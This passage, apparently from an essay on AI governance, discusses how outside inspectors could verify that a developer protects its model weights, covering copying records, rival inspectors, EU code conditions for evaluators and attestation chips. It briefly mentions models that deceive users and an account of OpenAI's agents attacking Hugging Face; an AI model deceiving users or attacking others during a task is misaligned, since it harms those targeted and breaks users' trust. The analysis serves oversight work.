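| Copying records | A random sample | How many of the sampled copies had two approvals |
| Outside tests | A summary, and interviews with the testers | Which attackers the testers imitated, and the result |
| Live defences | Nothing about alarm settings or unfixed flaws | Nothing |
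| Classified threat reports | Nothing | Nothing about whether the company chose the right attackers |

A public statement like this would be much more informative than calling the security "robust", and would give a thief little help once the company had fixed the faults. It could not show that the weights were safe from a foreign intelligence service, because the testers imitated a gang and the experts never saw what the government knows about spies. It also could not show that nobody had already stolen the weights.

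### Would allies or rivals make better visitors?

Allies could see more, because governments that already exchange intelligence might show one another the classified threat reports. An allied team could then judge whether the developer was preparing for the right attackers. But a British expert's praise for an American developer's security would do little to reassure the Chinese government.

Praise from Chinese experts would be more convincing, because they would have a strong reason to look for faults. But they might be spies, so the developer would have to replace the names on the access list with numbers. It would probably refuse to discuss its outside tests in any detail.

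A mixed team could divide the work so that the rivals chose which records to check and others inspected them. The developer would first compute a digital fingerprint of its copying records and give it to everyone. The Chinese experts would then pick 30 record numbers at random, and experts from a country both sides trusted would inspect those records and announce how many had two approvals. Because the developer had already shared the fingerprint, it could not correct a faulty record after learning which ones the Chinese experts had picked.

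The fingerprint shows that nobody changed the records during the visit, but not that the records were complete to begin with. A developer could keep a second set of servers and never mention them. IAEA safeguards inspectors face the same difficulty with undeclared nuclear sites, and an adviser who depends on the host's invitation is badly placed to solve it. A visit by rivals can therefore test whether a developer that wants to protect its weights is doing so competently, but it is much less useful if the rivals suspect the developer or its government of deceiving them.

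### A well-guarded model can still be dangerous

These visitors would check who can copy the files and whether the alarms work, but they wouldn't learn whether the model was aligned. A model that deceives its users can be stored just as securely as one that doesn't. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the harm came from what the models did while OpenAI was running them, and nobody needed to steal any weights.

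The European code has one commitment on security against theft and separate ones that require the developer to evaluate the model's abilities and tendencies and to make it safer. Evaluation needs different experts and different access than security does. The code suggests that 20 working days is enough for most evaluations, and evaluators may need to see the model's reasoning and internal calculations as well as its answers.

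A well-secured model can still be dangerous. A government that planned to use a model for mass surveillance or an attack would want strong security for it, and would pass the visit described above. Any public statement about the visit should therefore say that the team did not assess the model's behaviour or the owner's plans. People easily read more into a favourable verdict than it covers, as shown by the headlines about Pakistan's warheads after a mission that looked at a closed civilian plant.

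### When security keeps the inspectors out

People who evaluate a model's behaviour need access that a security team would rather not give. Under the European code, independent evaluators should be able to test the version with the fewest safety restrictions, which is also the version a criminal would most want. Under the same code, developers are also supposed to limit how many people have close access to the weights.

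Suppose that 50 employees have such access and that each has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking the weights in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 4.9 per cent. Giving the same access to three outside teams of ten evaluators would raise it to 7.7 per cent. The increase is far smaller if the evaluators can query the model but not copy it, though they may then miss problems that only its internal calculations would reveal.

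The Code handles the conflict mainly by setting conditions. Evaluators need their own security procedures and may have to pass background checks. The developer can let them work on its premises or on computers it supplies. Once a model is on the market, the developer generally can't delay publication of independent evaluators' findings by more than 30 working days, but it can ask for longer if publication would materially increase the risk. These compromises are reasonable when the company and the evaluators are under the same government or friendly ones, but they would not help much with a Chinese inspector who could never pass an American background check.

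Broader international agreements would need such inspectors. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favours building the means to halt dangerous AI development worldwide, which would require governments to monitor and evaluate one another's projects. Deterrence by sabotage would also depend on governments being able to see one another's progress. In both cases, barring all foreigners from a project would be a problem, even if its security staff thought it sensible. If a government classified its leading project as secret, even domestic auditors might lose access.

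### Letting outsiders check a model they cannot copy

Engineers have proposed ways around this conflict, most of which aim to let an inspector question a model without being able to take it. One is shared custody, in which the developer encrypts the weights and splits the key into two random-looking numbers, each useless alone. The developer keeps one and a regulator or another government holds the other. A chip that supports attestation, as described earlier, combines them only after both parties have approved the software it will run. The inspector sends test questions and receives the answers with the chip's signed statement.

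Parts of this already work, while others are little more than plans.

| Method | What an outsider can check | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Testing on the developer's premises | How the model behaves | In use |
| Digital fingerprints | That the tested model is the one on sale | Simple and ready to use |
| Chips that sign statements about their software | Which model and software gave an answer | Available, but not yet for the largest models |
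| Tamper-proof module with a shared key | That neither party can run or copy the weights alone | Proposed |

The European code asks for protected chips only "as appropriate", which is realistic given how immature they are. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts listed developing reliable methods for auditing AI companies among the ten most important remaining tasks. Some of the authors work for Irregular, which sells such audits, and they disclose that the recommendations could bring it business. RAND had independent reviewers check for bias. The commercial interest is real, but anyone who tried to carry out the invented visit would find that the field has no agreed way to do it.

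Better hardware would leave two problems unsolved. A chip can sign a statement about the copy of the weights it holds, but it can't rule out another copy on an ordinary server, so inspectors would still need a way to find undeclared computers. Both sides would also have to trust the chip. American companies design most of the best chips, so a Chinese inspector would have to consider whether the signed statement was deliberately false.
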